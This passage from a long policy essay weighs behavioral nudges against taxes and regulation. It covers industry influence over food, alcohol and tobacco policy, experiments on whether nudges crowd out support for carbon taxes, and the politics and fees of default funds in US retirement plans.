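These percentages are judgments about what companies would have done anyway. The evaluators had no comparison group and no record of conditions before the deal, so they could not measure its effect on health directly. Some of the food pledges also went beyond providing information. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* lists pledges to cut salt, saturated fat, trans fat and calories, and taking salt out of bread helps even customers who never read a label.

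The companies' stated motives only partly fit Chater and Loewenstein's account. They said they joined mainly to improve their reputations and meet their commitments to social responsibility, and to a lesser extent to stave off regulation. They have some reason to play down that last motive when talking to public health researchers. But companies also have an innocent reason to choose weak pledges, since stronger ones would put them at a disadvantage against rivals who promised nothing. A binding rule removes this problem by applying to all of them.

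### Sugar taxes

Britain later tried both approaches on sugar. In 2018 it introduced a tax on soft drinks that rises with their sugar content and exempts drinks with less than 5 grams per 100 milliliters. It also asked companies to cut the sugar in many other foods by 20 percent by 2020, with no penalty for failing. The government's final progress report, published in 2022, found that sugar had fallen by about 46 percent in the taxed category of drinks and by only 3.5 percent in the foods under the voluntary program. The tax doesn't explain the whole difference, because sweeteners can replace sugar more easily in a cola than in a cookie.

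Many drink makers avoided the tax by changing their recipes. Pell and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households*, found that a year after the tax began, households were buying as much soft drink as before but getting about 10 percent less sugar from it. Companies can accept a tax they can avoid by changing a recipe more easily than one they can avoid only by selling less. In late 2025 the government announced that from 2028 it would lower the threshold to 4.5 grams and extend the tax to sweetened milk drinks.

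American cities mostly tax sugary drinks by volume, so cutting some of the sugar doesn't reduce the tax. Drink makers have fought these taxes hard. In 2018 they backed a California ballot measure that would have made it harder for local governments to raise taxes of any kind. They withdrew it when the state legislature agreed to ban new local soda taxes until 2031. Legislators accepted the ban to protect the rest of local government's revenue. In 2023 a state appeals court struck down the ban's penalty for cities with their own charters, and voters in Santa Cruz approved a soda tax the following year.

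### Scotland's minimum price for alcohol

While drink companies in England were printing unit counts on bottles, the Scottish Parliament passed a binding law in 2012 that forbids retailers to sell alcohol below a minimum price per unit (10 milliliters of pure alcohol). A standard bottle of whisky contains 28 units, so at the planned price of 50 pence per unit, no shop could sell one for less than £14. The British government also promised a minimum price for England and Wales in 2012, but dropped the plan a year later.

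The Scotch Whisky Association and two Belgian bodies representing spirits and wine exporters challenged Scotland's minimum pricing law in court (Monckton Chambers, *Supreme Court victory clears way for Scotland to introduce minimum pricing*, 2017). Scottish ministers promised not to bring the law into force until the courts had decided. The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the association in *Scotch Whisky Association and others v The Lord Advocate and another* (2017), but the case had lasted five years, and the minimum price took effect only in May 2018.

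In court the whisky makers argued that a higher tax would work as well and restrict trade less. The judges disagreed, because a tax would also raise the price of drinks that were not the problem, and shops could absorb it by selling below cost. The argument does not show that the whisky makers wanted a higher tax, since lawyers may propose an alternative that their client does not want. In October 2026 the government announced that alcohol taxes would rise in line with inflation, which would only maintain their real value. The association called this a "disappointing blow", according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *October 2026* (2026).

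The minimum price seems to have saved lives. Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, compared Scotland with England, which had no minimum price, up to the end of 2020. They estimated that the policy cut deaths wholly caused by alcohol by 13.4 percent, or about 156 a year, with an uncertainty range of 69 to 243. Hospital admissions fell by an estimated 4.1 percent, but this could have been due to chance. The fall in deaths was mainly in poorer areas.

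Deaths fell by 13 percent although alcohol sales fell by only 3 percent. The usual explanation is that the heaviest drinkers buy the cheapest alcohol. However, *The impact of Scotland's minimum unit pricing for alcohol policy*, an interview study of people in treatment for their drinking, found no significant change in how much they drank, even though they faced higher prices. The share who paid less than 50 pence a unit on average fell from 60.6 percent to 6.3 percent. People in treatment may differ from other heavy drinkers, but the result leaves some doubt about who drank less.

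Later figures are harder to interpret because alcohol deaths rose across Britain during the pandemic. Alcohol-specific deaths in Scotland rose 13 percent, from 1,020 in 2019 to 1,152 in 2025, according to National Records of Scotland's *Alcohol-specific deaths 2025* (2026). In England the death rate was 29 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Alcohol-specific deaths rise in England in 2025* (2026). We would expect this difference if the minimum price still worked, but the pandemic may also have affected the two countries differently.

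Inflation had meanwhile weakened Scotland's minimum unit price for alcohol. By the end of 2024 it took 63 pence to match the original 50, according to *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* (Holmes, Morris and colleagues, 2026). Scotland raised the minimum to 65 pence in September 2024. The paper's model predicts that a minimum of 65 pence would reduce drinking by 12 percent compared with 50 pence, but it assumes that the increase came in 2019, when 65 pence was worth much more. Most of the actual increase only offset inflation. An industry that loses in court can therefore still regain much of what it lost if legislators forget to update the minimum. Wales has now also moved to 65 pence, and England still has no minimum price.

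### Tobacco companies against youth smoking

For food and alcohol companies, we mostly have to use their actions to infer what they wanted. For tobacco, we also have millions of pages of internal documents that lawsuits in the 1990s forced American cigarette makers to release.

From the 1980s, tobacco companies ran programs to discourage children from smoking. Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002), in *Tobacco Industry Youth Smoking Prevention Programs*, used internal industry documents to find out why. The programs presented smoking as a choice for adults and urged parents to talk to their children, but gave little information about addiction, disease or the effect of advertising. In 1991 a Philip Morris employee proposed judging one program's success by three measures, none of which was the number of children who smoked: fewer laws against the company's sales and marketing, more laws in its favor,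 and greater support from business, parent and teacher groups.

Tobacco companies' programs for retailers supplied signs and training to help shop staff refuse underage customers. The programs also gave the companies an argument against stricter enforcement, and allies among shopkeepers. DiFranza and Brown (1992) tested one program, "It's the Law", and found that participating shops were about as willing as others to sell cigarettes to children, although very few of the shops they visited had joined. Wakefield and colleagues (2006) studied the companies' television campaigns against youth smoking and found that older teenagers with more exposure to the ads aimed at parents were more likely to intend to smoke. This is only a correlation, but it gives no sign that the ads discouraged smoking.

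The documents are strong evidence for Chater and Loewenstein's claim about motive, at least for tobacco. The pattern also continued after the lawsuits. In 2018 the e-cigarette maker Juul was offering schools money to teach its own prevention curriculum, a program it dropped after criticism. Supermarkets and brewers may not have the same motives, since few companies have had to hide anything as damaging as the link between smoking and cancer.

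### Mild measures that companies fight

Companies often oppose warning labels that work, which suggests they don't like nudges as such. Pertschuk recalled that businesses asked Congress to block a ruling that made door-to-door encyclopedia sellers show a small card identifying themselves as sales representatives. In 2015 San Francisco passed a law requiring health warnings on ads for sugary drinks. The drink makers' trade association sued, and a federal appeals court blocked the law.

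Chile went further in 2016 and required black octagonal labels on the front of packaged foods and drinks high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories, despite strong opposition from food companies. Taillie and colleagues (2020) found that purchases of drinks that required the labels fell by about 24 percent. The same law restricted marketing to children and sales in schools, so the drop can't all be attributed to the labels, but the companies had reason to worry about them.

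The French label Nutri-Score grades foods from a green A to a red E. Several multinational companies first promoted a rival label based on portion size, which made foods that people eat in small servings look healthier. Danone, a French dairy company, adopted Nutri-Score early, but in 2024 it began removing the label from its drinkable yogurts after a revised formula gave them worse grades. The label was still voluntary and only gave information. The European Commission had promised to propose a compulsory label for the whole European Union by the end of 2022, but it missed that deadline.

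Cigarette makers reacted even more strongly to plain packaging. Since December 2012 Australia has required drab packs with large graphic warnings and the brand name in standard type. Smokers can still buy the same cigarettes, and the rule adds nothing to the price. The companies challenged the law in Australia's highest court, and Philip Morris also brought a claim under an investment treaty. Both challenges failed, and more than twenty countries have since adopted similar laws. A 2016 Australian government review attributed about a quarter of the fall in smoking in the three years after the rule took effect to the new packs and warnings. Although the rule is mild for smokers, it prevents manufacturers from using valuable trademarks, which would be a reason to sue even if sales held up.

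Companies also sometimes support binding rules. Scotland's main association of pub owners backed the minimum price because pubs already charged far more than 50 pence a unit and were losing customers to cheap supermarket alcohol. Some tobacco firms have also backed binding laws. On the whole, these cases fit the idea that companies support policies that do little harm to their own sales, and that they favor nudges mainly because most nudges are weak. But information can also help companies in court. Cigarette makers have defended themselves by arguing that smokers knew the risks, and a warning on every pack supports that argument.

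### Complements, conspiracies and corrupted research

Supporters of nudging reply that it was never meant to replace taxes and regulation. Sunstein and Thaler have both described nudges as complements to these measures, and Chater and Loewenstein acknowledge this. Campaigns against smoking have combined warnings with taxes and bans, and Scotland can have both unit labels and a minimum price for alcohol. The reply defends nudges in general, but not the Responsibility Deal, which Lansley explicitly offered as a better route than legislation.

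Sunstein also dismissed the account of corporate influence as a "conspiracy theory". Chater and Loewenstein, in *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, reply that corporate influence needs no secret plan, because each company can protect its own profits independently, as economists from Marx to Stigler have assumed. This seems right, although the companies that pooled $16 million to oppose the children's advertising rule were openly working together.

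Two commentators, Johnson and Dana, draw another reply from public choice. They agree that organized interests shape regulation, but think this calls for more caution about strong rules, because a bad regulation can do far more damage than a bad nudge. Chater and Loewenstein accept the need for caution and add that the worst regulations are those that powerful interests write for themselves. This doesn't really answer the objection, because if the food industry can weaken a set of voluntary pledges, it may be able to shape a sugar law too.

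In *The I-frame vs. S-frame*, Andreas and Jabakhanji think that Chater and Loewenstein blame companies too much and political ideology too little. They trace the focus on individual behavior to the belief, widespread since the 1980s, that governments should interfere as little as possible and that people are responsible for their own health. They don't test this explanation, but the "national nanny" editorial gives it some support. Pertschuk thought the editorial was so damaging because the *Washington Post* was a liberal newspaper and not sympathetic to the advertisers. The companies could use the language of personal responsibility partly because many people already believed in personal responsibility.

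Researchers who turned to taxes and regulation would still be exposed to corporate influence. Bright, Parry and Thoma point out in *The Influence of Private Interests on Research in Behavioural Public Policy* that private interests can affect the results of research as well as the choice of questions. Drug studies by researchers with industry ties are much more likely to reach conclusions that favor the industry, even when their methods show no obvious bias. A company can also find out which methods tend to give wrong answers and fund independent scientists who use them, which keeps the debate going without anyone falsifying results. The same tactics would work on studies of a sugar tax. Bright and colleagues note that Chater and Loewenstein's main remedy, asking behavioral scientists to be more aware of the problem, is itself aimed at individuals. They would rather change the rules on how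 companies can influence research.

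## Does offering a nudge weaken support for stronger measures?

Companies that back nudges do the most harm if offering a nudge makes people less willing to accept a tax or a rule. Researchers call this effect crowding out. Chater and Loewenstein rely on it when they argue that mild measures draw support away from larger reforms, but for years nobody tested it. In 2017 Thaler pointed out that the only reference given for the idea was a newspaper opinion piece by Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. David Hagmann and Emily Ho recall in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that the lack of evidence puzzled them. They then designed a series of experiments with Loewenstein to test his claim.

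### False hope of a cheap solution

In the first of their six experiments, published in 2019, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein had 201 Americans read about two climate policies, a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a nudge that would enroll households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The participants then imagined that they were policymakers. Half of them could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70 percent adopted the tax. The rest could also adopt the nudge, alone or with the tax, and only 55 percent of them adopted the tax.

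Some later experiments instead varied whether people decided on the nudge before or after deciding on the tax. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein also tested a retirement version. The nudge was a default contribution of 8 percent of pay to a workplace savings plan, and the stronger measure was a higher tax to fund larger benefits from Social Security, the American public pension.

| Stronger measure and participants | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
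|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first online sample | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, repeat | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax, costs to consumers stressed | 46% | 38% |
| Carbon tax, costs stressed again | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax, paired with the pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, order varied | 61% | 43% |
| Social Security tax, order varied | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, public policy graduates | 76% | 59% |
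| Social Security tax, public policy graduates | 64% | 54% |
| Carbon tax, final experiment | 70% | 60% |

Four of these falls could individually be due to chance, but support for the tax fell every time the nudge addressed the same problem. The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies. Crowding out ran in only one direction, since people who considered the tax first were just as keen on the nudge afterwards. The fall averaged 0.30 standard deviations across the climate experiments, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.37. If about half the public supports a tax, a fall of that size lowers support by roughly 15 percentage points.

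The public policy graduates were 641 alumni of a school at Carnegie Mellon University, and 54 percent of them had held jobs in which they influenced policy. Despite their training, they rated the green energy default on average as slightly more effective than the carbon tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. Among those with policy experience, offering the nudge reduced support for both taxes by a statistically significant amount.

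In the final experiment, some people learned that such defaults move only a fraction of households to green energy, that home electricity causes only a small part of emissions, and that the nudge would therefore do very little. Among them, 72 percent supported the tax, compared with 60 percent of people who considered the nudge without this information. Support for the nudge hardly changed (79 percent against 82). These results suggest that false hope about the nudge caused much of the fall in support for the tax. But 73 percent also supported the tax in another group, which was told nothing about the nudge's weakness and learned instead that governments could use the revenue to cut other taxes. The availability of a nudge also reduced support for the tax among people who already knew that the tax worked better. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein think that people exaggerate what a cheap policy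 can do because they want to avoid paying for an expensive one.

Part of the effect may come from the options people are given. When the only alternative to a tax is nothing, anyone who wants some climate policy has to pick the tax. If a nudge is also available, they can get some climate policy without the cost of the tax. They may overestimate how much the nudge achieves, but switching to it isn't inconsistent.

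A company that promotes a nudge to avoid a tax has no reason to tell people how weak the nudge is, but its opponents do. The correction in the experiment took only a few sentences. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) advises anyone running a behavioral program to state plainly how its effect compares with that of a tax.

### A sense of having done one's part

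People may also resist a tax because they think they have already done their part. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan shut down most of its reactors, and a campaign called *setsuden* ("power saving") urged households to use less air conditioning and unplug appliances. About four years later, Seth Werfel, a political scientist at Stanford, surveyed some 12,000 people in Japan. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* reports that half of them checked off the energy-saving steps they had taken during the campaign, while the others saw no checklist. People who filled in the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher carbon tax. They also ranked energy and the environment lower among national priorities.

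Werfel's experiment measures the effect of a reminder in a survey, not the effect of saving more energy. Both groups had lived through the same campaign, and the checklist only reminded half of the respondents of what they had done. People who save energy without thinking about it might react differently.

*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) attributes the effect to a belief that enough progress has been made. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) describes a follow-up that fits this explanation. Werfel gave the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it the first time, and those who checked the most boxes turned most strongly against government action. A checklist with a single, very easy action had no clear effect. He also tested whether people opposed the tax because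 they felt morally good about themselves, but the results were inconclusive.

Earlier research on such "spillover" from one green action to another was mixed. *Positive and negative spillover of pro-environmental behavior* (Truelove, Carrico and colleagues, 2014) describes some evidence for crowding out among American farmers. Those who had adapted their farming to climate change were less supportive of government action against it. But farmers who distrust the government may be quicker to adapt on their own. In another case, residents who received feedback on their water use saved water but seemed to use more electricity. Truelove and colleagues found that the electricity result passed only a lenient statistical test, and that the groups seemed to differ in just one of the six weeks of feedback. Truelove, Raimi and others later ran an experiment in which promoting plastic recycling lowered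 students' support for a campus nature-preserve fund. Raimi thinks crowding out is more likely when the two actions have little in common, as in this case.

Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) made the closest attempt to repeat Werfel's experiment, in *Moderating spillover*. They asked 3,182 Americans about a carbon tax in their own state, some of them after completing a checklist of 13 energy-saving habits. When the tax was described as costing the average consumer about $60 a month, the checklist lowered support by 0.16 standard deviations. People who had completed it agreed more often that the tax was unfair to them because they already did a lot. When the tax was described as paid by industry, the checklist made no difference. The wording about who would pay had a much larger effect than the checklist. Among people who had not completed the checklist, support was 0.98 standard deviations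 higher when industry appeared to bear the cost.

In a second experiment with 1,599 people, the tax was supported by 50 percent of those who saw no checklist and 45 percent of those who only filled one in, a gap that could be due to chance. Support was 57 percent in another group, who filled in the checklist and then wrote about how these habits related to their values, identity and views on how people should live. Across both experiments, the plain checklist lowered support by about 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 5 percentage points.

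Later results are mixed. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), a New Zealand study by Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown, involved 1,846 owners of small rural properties, according to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*. Those who first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste were less willing to support climate policy, such as higher fuel prices. The reading had less effect on their support for biodiversity policy, such as pest control. But three American surveys from 2021 and 2022, summarized in the Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior*, found no such loss. Reminders made people feel that they had done enough, but support for a carbon tax paid by individuals did not change, and support for one paid by companies rose.

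Most of these researchers changed only what people were thinking about, but Lacasse (2017), in *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, had some of her 125 participants take up a new green habit for three weeks. Those participants became more likely to contact their senator about climate change, and their support for emissions policies hardly changed. The sample was small, but the result gives no sign that taking personal action makes people politically passive.

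Participants in the experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein had only read about a default, so a sense of having done their part cannot explain the results. That feeling may also matter less for defaults than for other nudges, because when an energy company enrolls a household in a green plan, the household has made no effort to feel proud of.

### Limited attention

A nudge might also crowd out a tax by taking up time and thought. In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 1,800 people, using policies on climate change, retirement saving and public health. People who read about measures aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, were more likely than those who read about taxes and mandates to propose similar measures themselves and to hold individuals responsible for the problem. They were also more likely to donate to a group that educates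 individuals than to one that seeks larger reforms.

Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, looked for the same pattern in Iran and Australia and did not find it. In their first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated ten climate policies, of which eight, five or two were aimed at individuals, depending on the group. In the second, about 625 Australian adults rated only individual measures, only government policies, or none. Support for government policy was about the same in every group. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that the earlier participants may have repeated the kind of policy they had just read about because researchers asked them for their own ideas.

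These null results don't rule out a small effect. With about 100 people in each group, the first experiment could easily have missed an effect several times as large as the average in Maki's data below. Even the second could have missed a fall the size of the 5-point one that Sparkman and colleagues measured. Ghasemi's participants also didn't have to decide whether to adopt a nudge or a tax, so the results don't directly contradict the 2019 experiments. Among the Australian adults, those who reported seeing more individual measures in daily life did support climate policy slightly less, although this is only a correlation.

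Limited attention could matter most among policymakers, because a minister who spends a year on a pledge scheme has less time to draft a tax. None of these experiments tested that. The public policy graduates considered both policies within a few minutes and did not have to choose which one to work on. A better test would track how officials and legislators spent their time before and after a government began nudging.

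### The size of the effect

Maki, Carrico and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover*, combined the experiments on how one green action affects others. Taking one action made people more likely to say they intended to take another (by 0.17 standard deviations), but slightly less likely to actually take one (by 0.03). Support for environmental policy fell by 0.01 standard deviations, or about half a percentage point for a tax that about half the public supports. Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021), in *More green than gray*, combined 38 studies and found strong evidence that there is no spillover on behavior on average, but they did not examine policy support.

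An average near zero can hide effects that cancel out, such as a fall among people who only tick boxes and a rise among those who think about their values. Maki's figure also measures what happens after people do something green, whereas Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein studied people who could choose a nudge as policy and found a much larger effect.

How much crowding out matters depends on how much the nudge is worth compared with the tax. In the invented soda example, the tax was worth $22.5 million to consumers and the nudge $5.6 million. Suppose that the tax has an even chance of passing, and that the government will use the nudge if the tax fails. Proposing the nudge then helps consumers unless it lowers the chance of the tax by more than about 17 percentage points. If the tax had less than a one-in-four chance, proposing the nudge would help consumers even if it ensured that the tax failed.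 But if the tax had an even chance and the nudge were worth only a fiftieth as much, as may be closer to the truth for some climate nudges, a loss of about one percentage point would cancel the nudge's benefit.

Governments can also use both, and some researchers have measured how people respond. *Synergies of interventions to promote pro-environmental behaviours*, a meta-analysis, found that combinations of policies tend to work better than the best of those policies alone, especially when they pair nudges with financial incentives. But *Low taxes and informative nudges in the control of negative externalities*, a laboratory-style economic experiment, found that although adding a tax made the nudge work better, adding the nudge did not make a low tax work better. That is a problem for governments that hope a nudge will make up for a low tax until they can raise it. We can't tell from either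 result whether voters will accept the combination.

### From survey answers to laws

None of these studies shows that a nudge changed a law. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein acknowledge that their participants made hypothetical decisions and that the lawmaking process might limit the effect. They argue that officials respond to public opinion, so lower support should make a tax less likely. This is plausible, and a few percentage points can decide a referendum. Sparkman and colleagues mention the carbon tax that voters in Washington State rejected in 2018.

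A real campaign, however, would expose voters to more than a paragraph about a nudge. In one of the 2019 experiments, stressing what the carbon tax would cost consumers lowered support by 26 percentage points, about three times the effect of offering the nudge. Survey effects may also wear off. In *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, Fang and Innocenti (2023) showed Americans videos that explained a carbon tax or corrected their beliefs about other people's views. Support rose at first, but the gain faded after several months. If a nudge's effect on opinion fades as quickly, it would matter mainly when a vote is soon.

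Real policies can also build support for further ones. After England began charging for plastic bags, support for other charges on plastic waste increased, though a charge is stronger than a nudge. On sugar, the British government moved from voluntary pledges in 2011 to a tax on soft drinks in 2018. The pledges may have delayed the tax, or their weak results may have helped ministers justify it, and we can't determine which from survey experiments.

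## Who shaped automatic enrollment and default pension funds?

Retirement saving offers a long record of what happens once a nudge becomes law. Automatic enrollment affects whether people save. An employer that uses it deducts a set share of pay, often 3 percent, from new staff who don't opt out. Some employers also raise that share each year by default, which is called auto-escalation. The employer also has to choose a default fund, because many new savers never say how they want their money invested. That choice determines which company manages their money and collects the fees, perhaps for forty years.

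Madrian and Shea (2001) studied the default contribution rate and the default fund at a large American company. Thaler and Sunstein took the enrollment figures they cited from this study. The company automatically enrolled new hires at a 3 percent rate and put their money in a money market fund, which is very safe but earns little. Most of the people it enrolled this way kept both the rate and the fund. Chater and Loewenstein point out that the low default rate led some workers to contribute less than they otherwise would have.

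### The fight over the default fund

Before 2006, American employers had a legal reason to choose a low-risk default fund. If they put an employee's savings in stocks without her instructions and the market fell, she might sue. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 encouraged automatic enrollment and required the Department of Labor to write a rule on default funds. Employers who followed the rule would not be liable for investment losses (a "safe harbor"), but they still had to choose and monitor the fund carefully. They could use other kinds of fund, but without this protection.

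The department proposed to protect three kinds of default investment. A target-date fund shifts from stocks to bonds as the year a saver expects to retire approaches. A balanced fund keeps a mix of stocks and bonds that suits the workforce as a whole. In a managed account, a professional sets the mix according to each saver's age. The proposal left out stable-value funds, which pay modest interest under a guarantee that the balance will not fall. Life insurers sold many of these guarantees.

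Cammack (2006), writing for the American Council of Life Insurers, called the omission an "unacceptable shortcoming". She cited a survey in which more than 81 percent of plans with a default used a fixed-income fund, one that earns interest instead of owning stocks. She also argued that stable-value funds were good for savers because they typically cost less than the funds on the department's list. Over the previous fifteen years they had no losing quarters, while a typical balanced fund had 18. Many young workers also change jobs and cash out their savings, so they may not have time to recover from a fall in the market. A later letter from the council listed the Chamber of Commerce and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, as also asking for guaranteed products.

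In 2007 the insurers asked the White House budget office, which reviews major rules, to send back the rule on default investments. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the mutual fund industry's trade body, wrote to the same office to defend it. ICI (2007) simulated 5,000 investment histories for a worker who starts saving at 30. On average, she retired with more than twice as much in a target-date fund as in a stable-value fund. The simulations assumed that stocks would earn 3.4 percentage points a year more than stable-value funds after inflation and fees, roughly as they had since 1958. ICI also supported excluding money market funds as defaults, although its members sold them. This probably cost the members little, because they also sold the replacements.

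Representatives of the insurers' council and MetLife met OMB staff on July 27, according to OMB's *Meeting Record Regarding* (2007). OMB recorded another meeting four days later, which Labor Department officials also attended. By September, an insurance lobbyist admitted that the "odds are long", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Industry, Fearing 401(k) Default Rule, Touts GICs* (2007). The insurers' fallback was a transition rule for money already in their products.

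Supporters of stable-value funds failed to get them approved as long-term defaults. The Department of Labor's final rule, *Default Investment Alternatives Under Participant Directed Individual Account Plans* (2007), gave employers legal protection for new default contributions to these funds only during a saver's first 120 days. The department expected the funds to earn too little over a career. It also feared that employers would keep choosing them to avoid lawsuits, since they rarely show a loss, and that savers would take their inclusion as a government endorsement.

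The insurers did get their transition rule, which protected about $90 billion already in stable-value funds, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Defeat On 401(k) Default Investments Seen As Having Limited Impact* (2007). They also won permission to offer the approved kinds of default through variable annuities, an insurance product. A Citigroup analyst nonetheless called the default-investment rule a "huge victory for the mutual fund industry". He said Fidelity, a large fund company, had predicted that more than $100 billion could move from insurers to mutual funds within a year.

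Olson's theory that small, well-organized groups prevail doesn't predict the winner here, because insurers and mutual funds were both organized and had a great deal at stake. The letters show what each industry wanted, but not that the mutual funds changed anyone's mind. The department left stable-value funds out of its first proposal, before the recorded meetings at the budget office, and its main reason was sound for a young worker who stays invested. The transition rule is a clearer sign of influence, since insurers had openly sought it.

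The rule took effect in December 2007, just before the financial crisis. In 2008, target-date funds for people who planned to retire around 2010 lost nearly 24 percent on average, and the worst lost about 41 percent. Younger savers had decades to recover, but Cammack's warning about losses had proved right for people about to retire.

### Target-date funds and their fees

Employers now almost always choose target-date funds as the default. Vanguard (2026) reports that 98 percent of plans using its automatic enrollment service default to a target-date fund and only 1 percent to a money market or stable-value fund. Target-date funds held $4.8 trillion at the end of 2025, according to Morningstar's *Target Date Fund Landscape 2026* (2026). Five companies managed 80 percent of that money, and Vanguard alone managed 37 percent.

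The average yearly fee on target-date mutual funds has halved in a decade, to 0.27 percent of the balance in 2025, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Target Date Fund Assets Surge to $4.8T as CITs Gain Market Share* (2026). Fees fell even though companies with so many passive customers might have been expected to raise them. Managers still collected about $580 million more in fees in 2025 than the year before, because the funds had grown. Sater (2025), in *Target Date Fund Landscape 2025*, credits "good government policy combined with sound theory" with serving investors well. The falling fees are good evidence that a rule can enrich an industry and help savers at the same time.

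The company that administers a 401(k) plan often has a conflict of interest, because it sells its own funds and also helps the employer choose which funds to offer. *It Pays to Set the Menu* (Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu, 2016) examined the menus of more than 2,000 American plans between 1998 and 2009 and found that administrators were less likely to drop their own funds for poor performance than other companies' funds. The administrators might have had private reasons to expect a recovery, but their worst funds went on to lag by about 4 percent a year after adjusting for risk and style. Employees did not avoid these funds. The study covers whole menus and mostly predates the boom in target-date funds, so it shows how administrators can use their position but not how much default savers lose today.

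Balduzzi and Reuter (2019) found that, after the 2006 act, target-date funds with the same retirement year differed widely in risk and returns. Fund companies with a small market share took more unusual risks, apparently to stand out. Employers showed little sign of choosing funds based on the risks their own workers faced. Savers who never pick a fund may therefore bear risks that were taken to benefit the fund's manager.

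Even a small difference in fees matters over a career. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year, contributes 5 percent of it ($3,000) at the end of each year for 40 years, and never changes the default fund. The fund earns 5 percent a year after inflation and before fees. If *r* is the return after fees, she retires with

$3,000 × ((1 + *r*)^40 − 1) / *r*

The lower fee in the table is the current average for target-date mutual funds. The higher fee is what ICI assumed for stock funds in 2007. A target-date fund also holds bonds, so it would probably have charged somewhat less.

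| | Fee of 0.27% | Fee of 1.20% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly return after the fee | 4.73% | 3.80% |
| Total paid in | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Value at retirement of the first $3,000 | $18,200 | $12,800 |
| Value of the whole account at retirement | $339,000 | $272,000 |

The higher fee costs her $67,000, or 20 percent of her savings. Her first contribution loses 29 percent of its final value, because the manager charges the fee on it every year, while her last contribution loses nothing. She would hardly notice the higher fee at the time, because the difference is $93 a year on a balance of $10,000. But a company that manages $10 billion for people like her would collect an extra $93 million a year.

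### How much more do people save?

Automatic enrollment quickly raises the number of people with an account, but it adds less to their savings than that increase suggests. Choi, Laibson and colleagues' *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrollment, auto-escalation or both between 2005 and 2011, comparing 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from first-year contributions, much as the early research suggested, would put the average gain at 2.6 percent of income, but the paper's long-run estimate was 0.6 percent.

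Many employees eventually join a retirement plan without being enrolled automatically. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows participation among workers hired before automatic enrollment rising from about 25 percent in the first month to about 80 percent by the twentieth. Auto-escalation, which raises employees' contribution rates over time, also had less effect than expected. Early research found that 85 percent of employees accepted it, but in the larger sample of 21 plans that Choi and colleagues examined, only 43 percent did so when the first increase came due. Employees who left early often forfeited part of their employer's contributions. People leaving a job also withdrew 42 percent of the money in their accounts instead of keeping it for retirement.

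The nine firms may not be typical, and Choi and colleagues assumed that people who left would behave the same way under an identical plan at their next job. When they used the higher acceptance rate for auto-escalation that Vanguard reports, the gain from combining it with automatic enrollment rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of income. Choi still considers the effects positive on balance, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*. Some withdrawals may also be sensible, for example when someone has lost her job and has no other savings.

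These results make Cammack's point about cashing out look stronger than ICI allowed in 2007, when it replied that two-thirds of employees leave their savings invested or move them to another retirement account. The choice of fund also matters. In the fee example, losing 20 percent of the account is like cutting the contribution from 5 percent of pay to 4 percent, and that 1 percent is more than the 0.6 percent that automatic enrollment alone added on average. The comparison is rough because the average includes people who cash out early and pay fees for only a few years. But an expensive default fund could cancel much of the benefit for someone who would have joined a cheaper one on her own.

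### Workers without a workplace plan

A default can't help employees whose employer has no pension plan. Several states have therefore required such employers to enroll workers in a state-run retirement account unless they opt out. Oregon began in 2017. Chalmers, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Autoenrollment Retirement Plans for the People*, estimated that workers in Oregon's program earned an average of $2,365 a month after tax and that 38.2 percent left their jobs each year. Small accounts that close quickly bring in little fee income, so these workers were not obvious customers for private companies.

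Fund companies and business groups opposed the state programs. In 2016 the Labor Department issued a rule to protect the programs from challenges under federal pension law. Congress repealed it in 2017, with support from the Chamber of Commerce and ICI. Opponents argued that savers would lose federal protections and that employers would drop better private plans to use the free public one. The second fear seems to have been mistaken, because Bloomfield and colleagues later found in tax records that the state mandates led more firms to set up their own plans. A taxpayers' group also sued California, but a federal appeals court ruled for the state in 2021. Choi and colleagues counted ten states with such laws by the end of 2024.

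Fund companies and insurers welcomed the federal SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022, which sends new savings to private funds. As in the food and alcohol industries, companies' response to a binding rule depended on how it affected their sales. Since 2025, the act has required most 401(k) plans established after it passed to enroll employees automatically and raise their contributions over time. Older plans and employers with ten or fewer workers are exempt, and no employer has to offer a plan. In 2021, House Democrats had proposed that most employers without a plan enroll their workers in individual accounts, but the party dropped the idea from its spending bill.

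### Private assets in American default funds

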